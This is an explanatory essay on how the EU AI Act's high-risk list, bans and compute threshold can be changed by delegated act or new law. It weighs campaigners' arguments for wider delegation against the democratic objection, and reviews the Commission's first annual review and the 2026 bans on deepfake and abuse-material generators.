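# Updating the EU AI Act's risk lists and compute threshold by delegated act

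## What the AI Act lists, and who may change each list

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, adopted it in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It applies to companies that put AI systems or models on the EU market, wherever they are based, and to organisations that use AI systems in the EU.

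Most of the AI Act's strict duties depend on whether a company's intended use of AI is on one of the Act's lists, or on whether training its model took more than a set amount of computation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the Future of Life Institute and a coalition of civil society groups argued that such lists quickly become outdated and that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, should be able to revise them without a new law. The Commission can already do this for some of the lists.

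### The risk tiers

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) sorts AI systems into four levels: unacceptable risk, high risk, transparency risk, and minimal or no risk.

Article 5 of the Act bans AI practices that pose an unacceptable risk. For example, nobody may sell or use an AI system in the EU to build a facial recognition database by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV footage. Most of the bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

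High-risk systems are legal but subject to heavy duties. For example, the provider of software that screens job applicants has to run a risk management system, check the quality of the training data and keep technical documentation. A system can become high-risk in two ways. It can be a product that EU product law already regulates, or a safety component of one, or it can fall under Annex III, the high-risk list. This list has two levels. The top level consists of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The second level consists of specific use cases within each area, such as screening applicants under employment. The duties for systems on this list start on 2 December 2027.

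The transparency tier mostly requires disclosure. For example, a chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. The Act imposes almost no duties for minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters.

General-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and go into many different products, have separate rules, with a stricter tier for systemic-risk models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A developer that trains a large language model with 3 × 10^25 operations must therefore notify the Commission within two weeks. If training had taken 5 × 10^24 operations, the presumption would not apply, but the Commission could still place the model in the stricter tier by an individual decision.

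The design makes it fairly clear to companies whether the high-risk duties apply to them. But a stand-alone system as risky as anything in Annex III is subject to none of them if no entry describes it, so it matters a good deal who can add entries.

### A new law, a delegated act, or guidelines

The normal way to change the AI Act is to pass a new law under the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission proposes a text, Parliament and the Council amend it, and nothing changes until both have adopted the same version. Parliament and the Council changed the Act this way through their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025; Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it was the first substantive amendment to the Act and took effect on 27 July.

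A delegated act is a binding measure that the Commission adopts under a power given by an earlier law. The act can amend or supplement that law, but only the parts that the power covers. Parliament and the Council can block the act but cannot rewrite it.

The Commission also issues guidelines on how it interprets the Act. They do not bind companies or courts, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the text means. Guidelines cannot add or remove list entries, but they can matter a great deal to a company when it is unclear whether an entry covers its product. Article 6(5) required guidelines on high-risk classification, with worked examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission was still preparing them on 20 May 2026.

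### How a delegated act becomes law

Suppose the Commission wants to add a use case under the education heading.

The Commission can change the AI Act's lists only if the Act gives it the power to do so, and Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union limits such powers. A law may let the Commission amend or supplement its non-essential elements, but it must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. Only the legislature may decide the essential elements, which, according to the Court of Justice, include provisions that require political choices. Parliament and the Council may delegate less than the treaty permits, so the lack of a delegated power over part of the Act does not prove that the part is essential. Article 7 gives the Commission the power to amend the list of high-risk use cases, and Article 97 sets the procedure and time limits.

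The Commission then drafts the act and consults experts named by the member states, who advise but have no vote. Under the arrangements that the European Parliament and Council restated in 2026, both institutions receive all documents at the same time as the national experts, and their own experts may attend the meetings. Objections can therefore emerge well before the text is final.

Next, the Commission adopts the delegated act and notifies Parliament and the Council. Article 97 of the AI Act, in the version published in the EU's Official Journal in July 2026, gives the two institutions three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. The delegated act can enter into force only if neither objects in that time, or sooner if both tell the Commission that they will not object. The period varies between EU laws. The machinery regulation, for example, allows two months,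 which can be extended by another two.

An objection from either Parliament or the Council stops the act, but the majorities required are demanding. Under Article 290, Parliament needs a majority of its component members, which is 361 of 720 regardless of turnout, so abstentions and absences in practice help the act through. The Council needs a qualified majority, which takes account of both the number of member states and their populations. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, a proposal fails unless both institutions support it, whereas a delegated act takes effect unless one of them objects.

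Adopting a delegated act is simpler than passing a new law, but it is not necessarily fast. After drafting and consultation, the objection period can last six months if it is extended. By comparison, Parliament and the Council took about seven months from the Commission's proposal to their final votes on the 2026 law.

Either institution can also revoke the power itself at any time, with the same majorities. Revocation takes effect the day after its publication in the Official Journal, or on a later date set in the decision. It does not affect delegated acts already in force. If Parliament regretted the new education entry a year later, revoking the power would prevent further additions but would not remove that entry.

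The Commission's powers to change the high-risk list, the exemptions from it and the compute threshold last for five years from 1 August 2024, until the end of July 2029. The Commission must report on how it has used them at least nine months before they expire, by about the end of October 2028. They renew automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before they expire, by about the end of April 2029. Two powers that the 2026 law created last for five years from 27 July 2026.

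### What each route can reach

The table reflects the 2026 amendments. It follows the consolidated text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

| Part of the Act | How it can change | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | New law only | None beyond the ordinary legislative procedure |
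| Areas in the high-risk list (Annex III headings) | New law only, to add or widen an area | None beyond the ordinary legislative procedure |
| Use cases in the high-risk list (Annex III entries) | Delegated act to add, modify or remove (Article 7) | An added or modified use case must fall within an existing area and pose at least as much risk as those already listed; a removal must not lower overall protection |
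| Conditions that exempt some listed systems (Article 6(3)) | Delegated act to add, modify or delete (Article 6(6) and (7)) | Concrete and reliable evidence; no lowering of overall protection |
| Compute threshold (Article 51(2)) | Delegated act (Article 51(3)) | The change must be necessary to reflect the state of the art |
| Criteria for placing individual models in the systemic-risk tier (Annex XIII) | Delegated act (Article 52(4)) | The power covers specifying and updating the criteria |
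| Systems with transparency duties (Article 50) | New law only | None beyond the ordinary legislative procedure |
| Duties of high-risk AI in certain regulated products | Delegated acts, due by 2 August 2027 (Article 2(13)) | Product law must already give equivalent or higher protection |

The Commission can add use cases but not areas. It could add a new kind of student assessment, because education is already an area. It could not add a use that belongs to none of the eight areas, however strong the evidence of harm, and it could not widen an area to make the use fit.

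Article 6(3) narrows the reach of Annex III by exempting a listed system from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate job applications; improve the result of work that a person has already finished; detect patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment; or do preparatory work for an assessment. Providers judge for themselves whether a system qualifies, but they must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

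The Commission can narrow or widen the reach of the high-risk list by changing these conditions, without editing the list's entries. It may add or modify a condition where there is evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk. It must delete a condition where there is evidence that this is necessary to maintain the level of protection. A listed system that profiles people, meaning that it uses automated processing of their personal data to evaluate them, always counts as high-risk. The Commission cannot change this rule, because it is in a different subparagraph from the one the Commission may amend.

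The other powers also differ in whether the Commission may or must act. Article 7 permits but does not oblige the Commission to change use cases. Article 51(3), on the compute threshold, is worded as a duty, since the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" when necessary. It is debatable how far this duty binds the Commission, because the Commission also judges what is necessary.

Article 97 confers the power to amend the list of high-risk use cases from August 2024, but Article 7 is in a part of the Act that applies to systems on that list only from 2 December 2027. The European Commission considers that the Act's provision for monitoring and revision operates even before the high-risk rules apply.

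### The duties to review

Article 112 requires the Commission to assess once a year whether the prohibited practices and the high-risk list need amending, and to send its findings to Parliament and the Council. The Commission must take account of the positions of both institutions and of the AI Board, a body of member state representatives. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, is to develop an objective method for these assessments that lets outsiders take part. The first annual review is dated 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force.

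The Commission's duty is to assess and report. If it concludes that a use case is missing, it can then adopt a delegated act. If it finds a gap in the bans, it cannot act alone and has committed itself only to "consider the need to present a legislative proposal". The annual review lasts only as long as the delegation of power. It would presumably continue if the delegation is renewed in 2029, but if Parliament or the Council lets the delegation lapse, the annual review of the bans ends too, even though the Commission never had delegated power over them.

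The Commission reviews the areas less often. It must evaluate by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, whether to extend the existing headings or add new ones, so it left the areas out of its first annual review. The same deadline applies to its evaluation of the systems with transparency duties. It must also report on the Act as a whole by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission may propose a new law before these deadlines.

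The Commission must change the compute threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, but the annual review under Article 112(1) does not cover the threshold.

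## The argument for delegated updates and the democratic objection

The case for letting the Commission update the Act's lists rests on four premises:

1. Uses of AI change faster than the EU passes laws.
2. A fixed list therefore misses new harms.
3. A delegated act is quicker than a new law.
4. Clear criteria keep the Commission's power in check.

The campaigners shared most of this reasoning but drew different conclusions from it. They were responding to the Commission's proposal of April 2021, which let the Commission add new use cases to the high-risk list but not new areas, and did not let it change the bans or the transparency duties.

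### Who asked for what

The digital rights organisation Access Now (2021) wanted the bans in Article 5 to be updatable. In August 2021 it asked for criteria defining an unacceptable risk and a way to ban further practices that met them. It suggested giving this power either to the planned European AI Board, if the law made the Board properly independent, or to the Commission, which would act by delegated act but to which regulators could give binding opinions.

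Three months later, 114 civil society organisations, including Access Now, asked for more in *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021). They wanted the Commission to be able to update the bans, the transparency list and the area headings by the procedure already proposed for high-risk use cases. They also wanted criteria for the bans and the transparency list, and the immediate addition of healthcare and insurance as new areas.

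The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute based in London and Brussels, sought a wider delegated power only for the high-risk list, and wanted legislators to ban emotion recognition and biometric categorisation in the text of the Act. Its *People, risk and the unique requirements of AI* (2022) described the power to add only use cases as "partial futureproofing" and proposed letting the Commission add areas too. It also called for judicially reviewable criteria for every risk category, covering systemic and environmental harm. Under its proposal, members of the public could flag systems they thought belonged on the list, and the Commission would have to give a timely, reasoned response.

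The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) repeated these demands and added two. If the law set a threshold for the most important AI models, the EU should review and update it every 12 months. A standing citizens' panel should advise on changes to the high-risk list and on secondary legislation, which includes delegated acts.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, also wanted the Commission to be able to reach new sectors. Its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) proposed changing a few words of Article 7 to allow this.

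### Two redrafts of Article 7

Article 7 lets the Commission add a use case only if it falls within an existing area and poses at least as much risk as those already listed. The Ada Lovelace Institute would have deleted the area condition and kept the test of comparable risk. The Future of Life Institute would have kept both conditions but required only "one of" them. The results differ:

| Could the Commission add a system that is... | Article 7 as proposed and adopted | Ada Lovelace Institute | Future of Life Institute, read literally |
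|---|---|---|---|
| in a listed area, with comparable risk? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| in a listed area, with lower risk? | No | No | Yes |
| outside the listed areas, with comparable risk? | No | Yes | Yes |
| outside the listed areas, with lower risk? | No | No | No |

Under the Future of Life Institute's wording, the Commission could have made school timetabling software high-risk without showing that it was dangerous, because education is a listed area. This was probably a drafting slip, since the institute's justification dealt only with harm in unforeseen sectors. The Ada Lovelace Institute's wording covers those sectors while still requiring the Commission to show danger in listed areas.

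Even so, deleting the area condition would have made the Commission rely much more on the test of comparable risk. It would have had to compare, say, an environmental use of AI with the scoring of exams, and the risks of the two have little in common.

### How well the premises hold up

The EU adopted the original Act more than three years after the Commission proposed it, and the duties for systems on the high-risk list start more than six and a half years after the proposal. But the 2026 amendments took only about seven months. The EU can legislate quickly when its institutions agree, so the premise that AI outpaces the law is strongest for contested changes, which are also the changes that most warrant a full legislative procedure.

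The high-risk list describes systems by their purpose, so new technology does not always make an entry obsolete. Software that screens job applicants is on the list whether it uses a simple statistical formula or a large language model. The list becomes outdated when people find a new use for AI, or when better technology makes a harmless use dangerous.

The campaigners' own examples give limited support to the premise that a fixed list misses new harms. The 114 organisations named healthcare and insurance; the Future of Life Institute named finance, healthcare and the environment. Companies already used AI in these fields in 2021. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the proposal put deepfakes and emotion recognition in too low a category, but the Commission knew about both and had chosen where to put them. These examples suggest that the list was incomplete or mistaken from the start, rather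 than out of date. Legislators could correct such faults before adopting the Act, and sometimes they did. For example, the adopted Act lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance as a use case under essential services. Systems left off the list also remain subject to other EU law, such as data protection and discrimination law.

A delegated act may not save much time, given the drafting, the consultation and the objection period. It mainly saves the Commission political effort, because the Commission does not have to assemble a majority in each institution for an agreed text. While a law is still being negotiated, leaving rules to secondary measures can even be slower. Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, set out the Future of Life Institute's view that rules for general-purpose AI belonged in the Act itself. They warned that leaving these rules to implementing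 acts, in which the Commission lays down uniform conditions for applying a law, would delay them beyond the Act's two-year transition period.

The premise about criteria is the weakest. Article 7 lists factors the Commission must consider, including how widely a system is used, how autonomously it operates, what harm it has already caused, whether its decisions can be reversed, and how large its benefits are. But it does not specify how much weight each factor carries, so two Commissions could apply the same criteria to the same evidence and reach opposite but defensible decisions.

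Criteria for bans are even harder to write. Access Now proposed banning systems that posed "unacceptable" risks to fundamental rights, which largely restates the question. Another of its criteria was that the risks were likely to fall disproportionately on marginalised groups. The draft joined most of the criteria with "or", so meeting this one alone would apparently have been enough for a ban. Many systems make more errors for some groups than for others, and for most of them the Act requires testing and better data rather than banning them.

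Judicial review would help, but unevenly. EU courts usually overturn complex assessments of this kind only for a manifest error, and a company facing new duties has a much better chance of bringing a case than a person harmed by a system that the Commission declined to list. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposed right to a reasoned response would have partly corrected this imbalance by making the Commission explain its inaction. The adopted Act contains no such right, although the method for the annual review must let outsiders take part.

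### What ChatGPT showed

The best evidence that a list can quickly become outdated comes from general-purpose AI. The 2021 proposal sorted systems by their intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specified. This suits a tool for scoring exams, but not a language model that can score exams, draft contracts and write software, and whose developer has no single use in mind.

Such models already existed. Boine and Rolnick (2023) point out in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* that OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model without an intended purpose, in June 2020, ten months before the Commission's proposal. They trace the gap to the Commission's White Paper of February 2020 that set out an approach based on sector and intended use, which the proposal kept.

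In March 2022 the Future of Life Institute warned that general-purpose systems could spread to new fields "much faster than the EU can adopt new acts". It proposed duties for their providers, including an assessment by an outside body before release. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), published that May, records that the Slovenian Presidency of the Council had already drafted an article on such systems and that several parliamentary committees had suggested amendments. Part of the debate was whether to exclude these systems from the Act. ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI, warned that an exclusion would push the whole burden of compliance onto the businesses that built products on them.

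OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Boine and Rolnick, policymakers then realised how large the gap was and added provisions late in the process to a text built around end uses. The Council's version of December 2022 covered general-purpose AI systems, and Parliament's version of June 2023 added duties for foundation models, the large models that other developers build on. The adopted Act gives general-purpose AI models their own chapter. About 19 months passed between ChatGPT's release and the Act's adoption.

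The central idea of the 2021 proposal was out of date before any of its rules applied. But a power to add use cases would not have solved the problem. The Commission could have listed particular uses of ChatGPT, such as marking essays, one at a time, but it could not have created a new category of regulated model with its own duties and threshold. Under either redraft of Article 7, it might have tried to list general-purpose systems as a whole by arguing that their risk was comparable. That would have applied duties designed for systems with a known purpose to systems without one.

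Here too, the Future of Life Institute proposed covering general-purpose systems in the Act "by default" rather than relying on delegated acts. The legislature eventually wrote rules for these systems, which it could do fairly easily because the Act was still a draft. If ChatGPT had appeared a year after adoption, the Commission would have had to propose a new law, and nobody can know how long that would have taken.

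### The democratic objection

The objection to wider delegation is that decisions about which uses of AI to ban or burden are political, and elected legislators should make them. Whether the police may scan the faces of everyone in a public square depends on how much privacy people should give up for security, a question that evidence can inform but not settle. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of imposing costly duties on every company in a market.

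Under the ordinary legislative procedure, Parliament can narrow a ban, add an exception or trade one provision for another. With a delegated act, it can only accept or reject the Commission's text. If the Commission bans two practices in one act, and most members support one ban but oppose the other, Parliament still has to accept or reject both. Because rejection needs a majority of all members, an act can become law even if most of those voting oppose it.

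EU law gives the objection legal force. In 2012, the Court of Justice annulled measures for sea patrols coordinated by Frontex, the EU's border agency, in Parliament v Council (C-355/10). The Council had adopted the measures under powers in the Schengen Borders Code, without a new law. They covered how border guards could stop, board and search ships, and where they could take the people on board. The Court held that rules of this kind required political choices between conflicting interests, and that they interfered with fundamental rights so much that the legislature had to be involved.

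A power to amend Article 5 of the AI Act would be vulnerable on both grounds. Each ban involves weighing the interests of companies or public authorities against those of the people affected. Lifting or narrowing the ban on police facial recognition would especially resemble the sea patrol case, because it would widen the state's coercive powers. The existing power over use cases is easier to defend because the legislature chose the eight areas and the level of risk, and the Commission works within them. The area condition that the campaigners wanted to remove therefore helps make the power lawful. The Court has not ruled on any of this for the AI Act.

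*Delegated Powers, Political Choices*, published on I-CONnect, the blog of the International Journal of Constitutional Law, makes the democratic objection to the EU's risk-based regulation in general. It draws criteria for telling which choices are political from the case law on Article 290 and from the Meroni doctrine, which limits how far the legislature can transfer its responsibilities to other bodies. This case law is a particular problem for Access Now's idea of an independent Board with the power to extend the bans, because Article 290 allows the legislature to delegate the amendment of a law only to the Commission.

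Supporters of strict rules have another reason to be cautious about delegated updates. The Article 7 proposed in 2021 let the Commission add high-risk systems but not remove them, and the 114 organisations wanted the same mechanism for the bans. The adopted Article 7 also allows removals. If the legislature had extended that version to the bans in Article 5, a Commission that wanted to deregulate could have lifted them.

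### The replies

Defenders of delegation can point to the controls in Article 290 TFEU and Article 97 of the AI Act. Parliament or the Council can veto an act, revoke the power, or oppose its otherwise automatic renewal at the end of each five-year term. The courts can annul an act that exceeds the power. But these controls mostly work by stopping the Commission, and none of them lets Parliament amend a text.

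The Ada Lovelace Institute's citizens' panel would have involved people affected by AI systems. The Institute modelled the idea partly on its own Citizens' Biometrics Council in the UK. A panel could tell the Commission how people view a practice before it drafts anything, which the formal veto cannot do. But the panel would have been only advisory, and voters could not have removed its members.

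A better reply is that inaction is political too. If a harmful use stays off the list for three years because the institutions are busy or divided, people continue to be harmed without any legislator having to vote for that outcome. This is a good argument for letting the Commission act within limits that the legislature has set, but a much weaker one for letting the Commission choose those limits.

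The 114 organisations were themselves uneasy about delegation in another part of the Act. Companies can show that they meet the high-risk requirements by following technical standards written by European standards bodies. The coalition described these bodies as "opaque private bodies largely dominated by industry actors". It wanted the standards confined to technical matters, leaving political and fundamental rights decisions, including how to reduce bias, to EU legislators.

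It is reasonable to treat the Commission differently from a standards body, because the Commission is a public institution whose delegated acts Parliament can veto, while a standards body is not accountable to voters or Parliament in the same way. But the coalition also wanted issues that were not purely technical to stay within the legislative process, and banning an entire practice is a larger political decision than choosing a method for reducing bias. Its two demands are hard to reconcile unless the criteria for bans leave the Commission very little to decide, and Access Now's draft gave the Commission broad discretion.

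### Broad definitions instead of updatable lists

A rival approach is to write the law so that it rarely needs updating. Technology neutrality is the principle that a law should regulate what a technology does, or its effects, without favouring or singling out particular techniques. The Act's definition of an AI system follows this principle. It refers to machine-based systems that infer how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, without naming methods such as deep learning.

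*LLMs Meet the AI Act* recommends ways to meet technological change without continually revising the law. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, judged the Act against the principle of neutrality and found that some provisions risk locking in particular technologies and business arrangements. The Act assumes a certain chain of companies between a model's developer and its final user, but real chains are more complex and keep changing. Adding use cases to Annex III would not fix this, because the problem is how the Act divides responsibility between companies.

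*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that rules designed to survive technological change unaltered cannot govern something as changeable as AI. It proposes modular rules that regulators can revise separately, continuous monitoring, and several triggers for revision. These proposals are closer to the campaigners' position, but they go well beyond a longer list of delegated powers.

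The ChatGPT episode counts against relying on technological neutrality alone. The 2021 definition of AI was broad enough to include a system that generates text, but the duties depended on an intended purpose. Legislators closed the gap with rules for one specific kind of technology, although France, Germany and Italy objected that the Act should regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself. The compute threshold, whose level is disputed, is even less neutral. Yet these rules brought into the Act models that its neutral provisions had largely missed.

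Broad wording does not avoid delegation either. *Delegating the law of artificial intelligence*, a doctoral thesis at the European University Institute, treats technology-neutral regulation as a question of who receives the power to decide. If the Act replaced the high-risk list with a general duty covering every AI system that poses a serious risk to fundamental rights, no such system would be left out. But each company would have to judge whether its own product was covered, regulators and standards bodies would interpret the duty, and courts would settle disputes years later, all without a parliamentary veto.

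## How the high-risk list and the bans have been updated

As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have used its power to change the high-risk list. Parliament and the Council added two bans in July 2026 through a new law.

### The test for a new high-risk use case

A new use case must fall within a listed area and pose at least as much risk as the systems already on the list. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III* reproduces all eleven criteria the Commission must consider when judging that risk. They include how widely people use the system, what data it processes, how large its benefits are, how severe the harm could be and how many people it could affect. The Commission must also consider whether those affected can realistically opt out, whether they are vulnerable because of, for example, their age or economic position, and how far existing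 EU law already prevents the harm or offers redress.

The Commission can act before people have been hurt, because documented allegations and significant concerns also count as evidence. But it considers that new technology or public concern is not enough without a demonstrable risk.

AI cameras that detect traffic offences, for example, meet the area condition because they fall under law enforcement. But the Commission found that they pose less risk than the systems already on the list, mainly because traffic offences are typically administrative and have milder consequences than crimes. It therefore saw no reason to add them.

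Article 7 does not specify which listed system the Commission should compare a new use case with. The list includes software that watches for cheating in exams and software that helps officials assess asylum claims. The Commission could add many more use cases if it compared them with the least risky entry than if it compared them with a typical one.

The test for removal is different. The system must no longer pose any significant risk, and removing it from the list must not lower the overall level of protection under EU law. The Commission therefore cannot remove a use case just because it has become less risky than the others. If software for screening job applicants became much fairer but still posed a significant risk of discrimination, it would have to stay on the list.

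### AI companions and the area condition

One member state asked the Commission whether self-help chatbots, which offer emotional support or guidance on mental health, should count as high-risk. Respondents to a public consultation repeatedly raised concerns about these chatbots and about AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or partner.

EU law already covers some self-help chatbots. A chatbot that claims to treat depression is probably a medical device, which has its own strict rules. One that causes significant harm by manipulating users or exploiting their vulnerabilities may fall under an existing ban. Chatbots that infer users' emotions from their faces or voices are already on the high-risk list. But the Commission found that most other self-help chatbots fit none of the listed use cases.

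That alone would not prevent a delegated act, because the act would add a new use case. The difficulty is the area condition, since none of the eight areas obviously covers a conversation with an AI companion at home. The user is not applying for a job, sitting an exam or claiming a benefit. The closest area, essential services, might cover a chatbot that a public health service offers to patients waiting for therapy, but hardly one that a company sells as entertainment. If the Commission listed companions anyway, a provider could ask the EU courts to annul the delegated act for exceeding the Commission's power.

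The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal to delete the area condition would have removed this obstacle, leaving only the question of risk. Some criteria support listing companion chatbots, since many users may be young or lonely and the harm to their mental health could be severe. Others weigh against it, since users can in principle stop at any time, some benefit, and other EU laws deal with part of the problem. The Commission wanted more evidence before considering any change, so it might not have listed these chatbots even with the wider power.

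A delegated act would also have imposed the standard high-risk duties, which are not aimed at emotional dependence. On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed a separate law, the EU KIDS Act. It would require providers of AI companions that minors can access to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). The same duty would apply to many general-purpose chatbots.

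This addresses the problem more directly than an entry on the high-risk list would, but only for services open to minors. Parliament and the Council still have to adopt it. Roeingh also questions how a provider can test for a harm that may emerge only over time. Companions also remain on the Commission's agenda under the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* (2026), the AI Office presented them in November as a possible topic for advice from the Forum, an official advisory body.

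### The first annual review

For its first annual review, published in May 2026, the Commission consulted the member states, held a public consultation and analysed reports of AI incidents. It recommended no change to the high-risk list.

| Evidence | Period | On the high-risk list | On the bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member states | May and June 2025 | Many saw no need for change; seven confirmed this in writing | Most of those present saw no need for change; nine confirmed this in writing |
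| Public consultation, 547 responses | 6 June to 18 July 2025 | About 20% suggested additions or extensions | Slightly more than 10% suggested new bans |
| 3,791 reported incidents | January 2024 to May 2025 | About 10% examined closely | About 20% examined closely |

The consultation figures probably understate the demand for change, because the Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the list. They also don't measure public opinion, because 409 of the 547 respondents answered for organisations, including 150 companies and 56 civil society groups.

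The incidents came from a database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The database uses AI to collect public reports, mostly from the media. Almost half of the incidents fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws, such as those on copyright. The Commission examined about 30%, or more than 1,100 incidents, in detail.

News reports are a poor guide to some of the harms that the high-risk list addresses. If a landlord's software wrongly rejects a tenant, for example, the tenant may never learn that AI was involved. A lack of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence of safety, but the Commission cited it as one reason not to list AI systems that people use to teach themselves.

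Political disinformation was the clearest candidate for a delegated act in the incident data. A significant number of incidents belonged to the area of justice and democratic processes but did not clearly fit any of its use cases, so a new use case would have met the area condition. The Commission instead pointed to other rules, including the duty to label deepfakes and the EU law on political advertising. It also promised to clarify in guidelines whether the existing entry on systems that influence elections covers some political disinformation campaigns. That is a sensible first step, but guidelines cannot extend the entry to campaigns it does not cover.

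The Commission also marked several other uses for monitoring, including tenant screening, eligibility checks for telecoms and utilities, car and home insurance, debt collection, and systems that keep critical infrastructure running but are not safety components. Most of these could plausibly fit within an existing area, so the Commission could add them by delegated act if it found enough risk.

The evidence was old by the time the Commission published the review. The incident data had ended almost a year earlier and the consultation ten months earlier.

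The Commission's main reason for caution was that it was too early to judge. The high-risk duties did not yet apply, the guidelines on classification were unfinished, and the member states had little practical experience. This is a good reason not to draw conclusions about how well the duties work, but a weaker one for not adding a use case, because the test in Article 7 is mainly how risky a system is, which the Commission can study before the duties start.

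If the Commission waits for experience with the duties, much of its current term of delegated power could also pass. The duties now start in December 2027, about eleven months before the Commission must report on how it has used the power.

### The gap in the bans

Article 5 contains no criteria for new bans, so the Commission inferred two conditions from the purpose of the existing ones:

1. An AI practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights, and no existing ban covers it.
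2. Other EU laws leave a gap in protection.

The Commission also looked for practices that were especially harmful and abusive. These conditions guide its assessment but do not bind Parliament or the Council. They leave a lot to judgement, much like the criteria Access Now proposed in 2021.

Most suggestions were not adopted. One member state proposed banning AI systems that develop or spread malware, but the Commission thought other EU laws probably dealt with the risks. Several respondents wanted to ban emotion recognition in migration. The Commission replied that there was no empirical evidence that the high-risk duties were insufficient, but those duties did not yet apply, so such evidence could hardly have existed.

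The Commission found a potential gap in Article 5 for AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent. The article already banned certain systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. But a man who uses an app to create a fake nude image of a colleague does not manipulate her into doing anything, so these bans do not apply.

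Other laws did not fully close the gap. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a policy brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, points out that the Digital Services Act mainly addresses how such images spread on platforms. National laws vary widely. A ban in the AI Act would also reach the companies that supply the tools.

The Commission said it would analyse the gap further. By then, Parliament and the Council had already agreed to close it.

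### How Parliament and the Council added two bans

The new bans are part of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed this law to simplify the AI Act and delay some of its duties. Parliament and the Council added the bans during negotiations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the law |
| 13 March 2026 | The Council adopts a position that includes the new bans |
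| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts a position that includes a ban on sexual deepfake systems |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and the Council reach a provisional deal |
| 20 May 2026 | The Commission reports the gap in its first annual review |
| 27 July 2026 | The law enters into force |
| 2 December 2026 | The new bans start to apply |

Scandals over sexual deepfakes had increased the pressure for a ban, according to a press release from a liberal group in Parliament (Petre, 2026, *Renew delivers nudification ban and simplified AI Rules*). The idea had broad support, and Parliament backed its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Act*).

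The Council's version, unlike Parliament's, also covered child sexual abuse material, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI*. The final law has separate bans on that material and on realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent.

Each ban covers companies that supply AI systems whose purpose is to generate the prohibited material. It also covers companies whose systems can foreseeably and reproducibly generate it without significant technical changes, if they have not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. A general image generator with effective filters therefore remains legal, even if someone occasionally finds a way around them. People and organisations that use AI systems violate the bans only if they set out to create such material.

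MLex's *Common position on AI Act changes endorsed by EU countries* (2026) reported that governments wanted a late exception to the bans to let police generate synthetic abuse material to infiltrate criminal networks. The final text respects defences in national law, which can cover criminal investigations and safety testing. The European Parliament and Council had to justify the bans' limits on freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business.

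This episode supports the democratic objection to delegated bans. Parliament and the Council combined their versions and negotiated the exceptions, which they could not have done with a delegated act. The episode also weakens the claim that only the Commission can respond quickly to a new harm, since the two institutions acted before the Commission published its assessment.

### How the speeds compare

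The law entered into force 250 days after the Commission proposed it. The bans took only 136 days from the Council's position of 13 March to entry into force, because Parliament and the Council could add them to a law they were already negotiating.

A delegated act requires time for the Commission's drafting and consultation, plus the objection period. If the objection period ran to the full six months, a delegated act would have taken longer than this law's 250 days once drafting and consultation exceeded about ten weeks. With the basic three-month period, drafting and consultation could have lasted about five months before the act took longer. The comparison makes the new law look somewhat faster than it was, because the 250 days exclude the Commission's work before the proposal.

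The new law also passed unusually quickly. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and the EU institutions wanted to postpone them before then. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that they separated the AI proposal from a wider package of digital laws and fast-tracked it to meet this deadline. The proposed changes to data protection and cybersecurity law, which the Commission had published on the same day, were still under negotiation when the AI law took effect. The bans thus benefited from a deadline unrelated to deepfakes. They might have taken longer as a separate proposal, although their broad support would have helped.

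### What else the new law changed

The law that added the bans also postponed the duties for systems on the high-risk list from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

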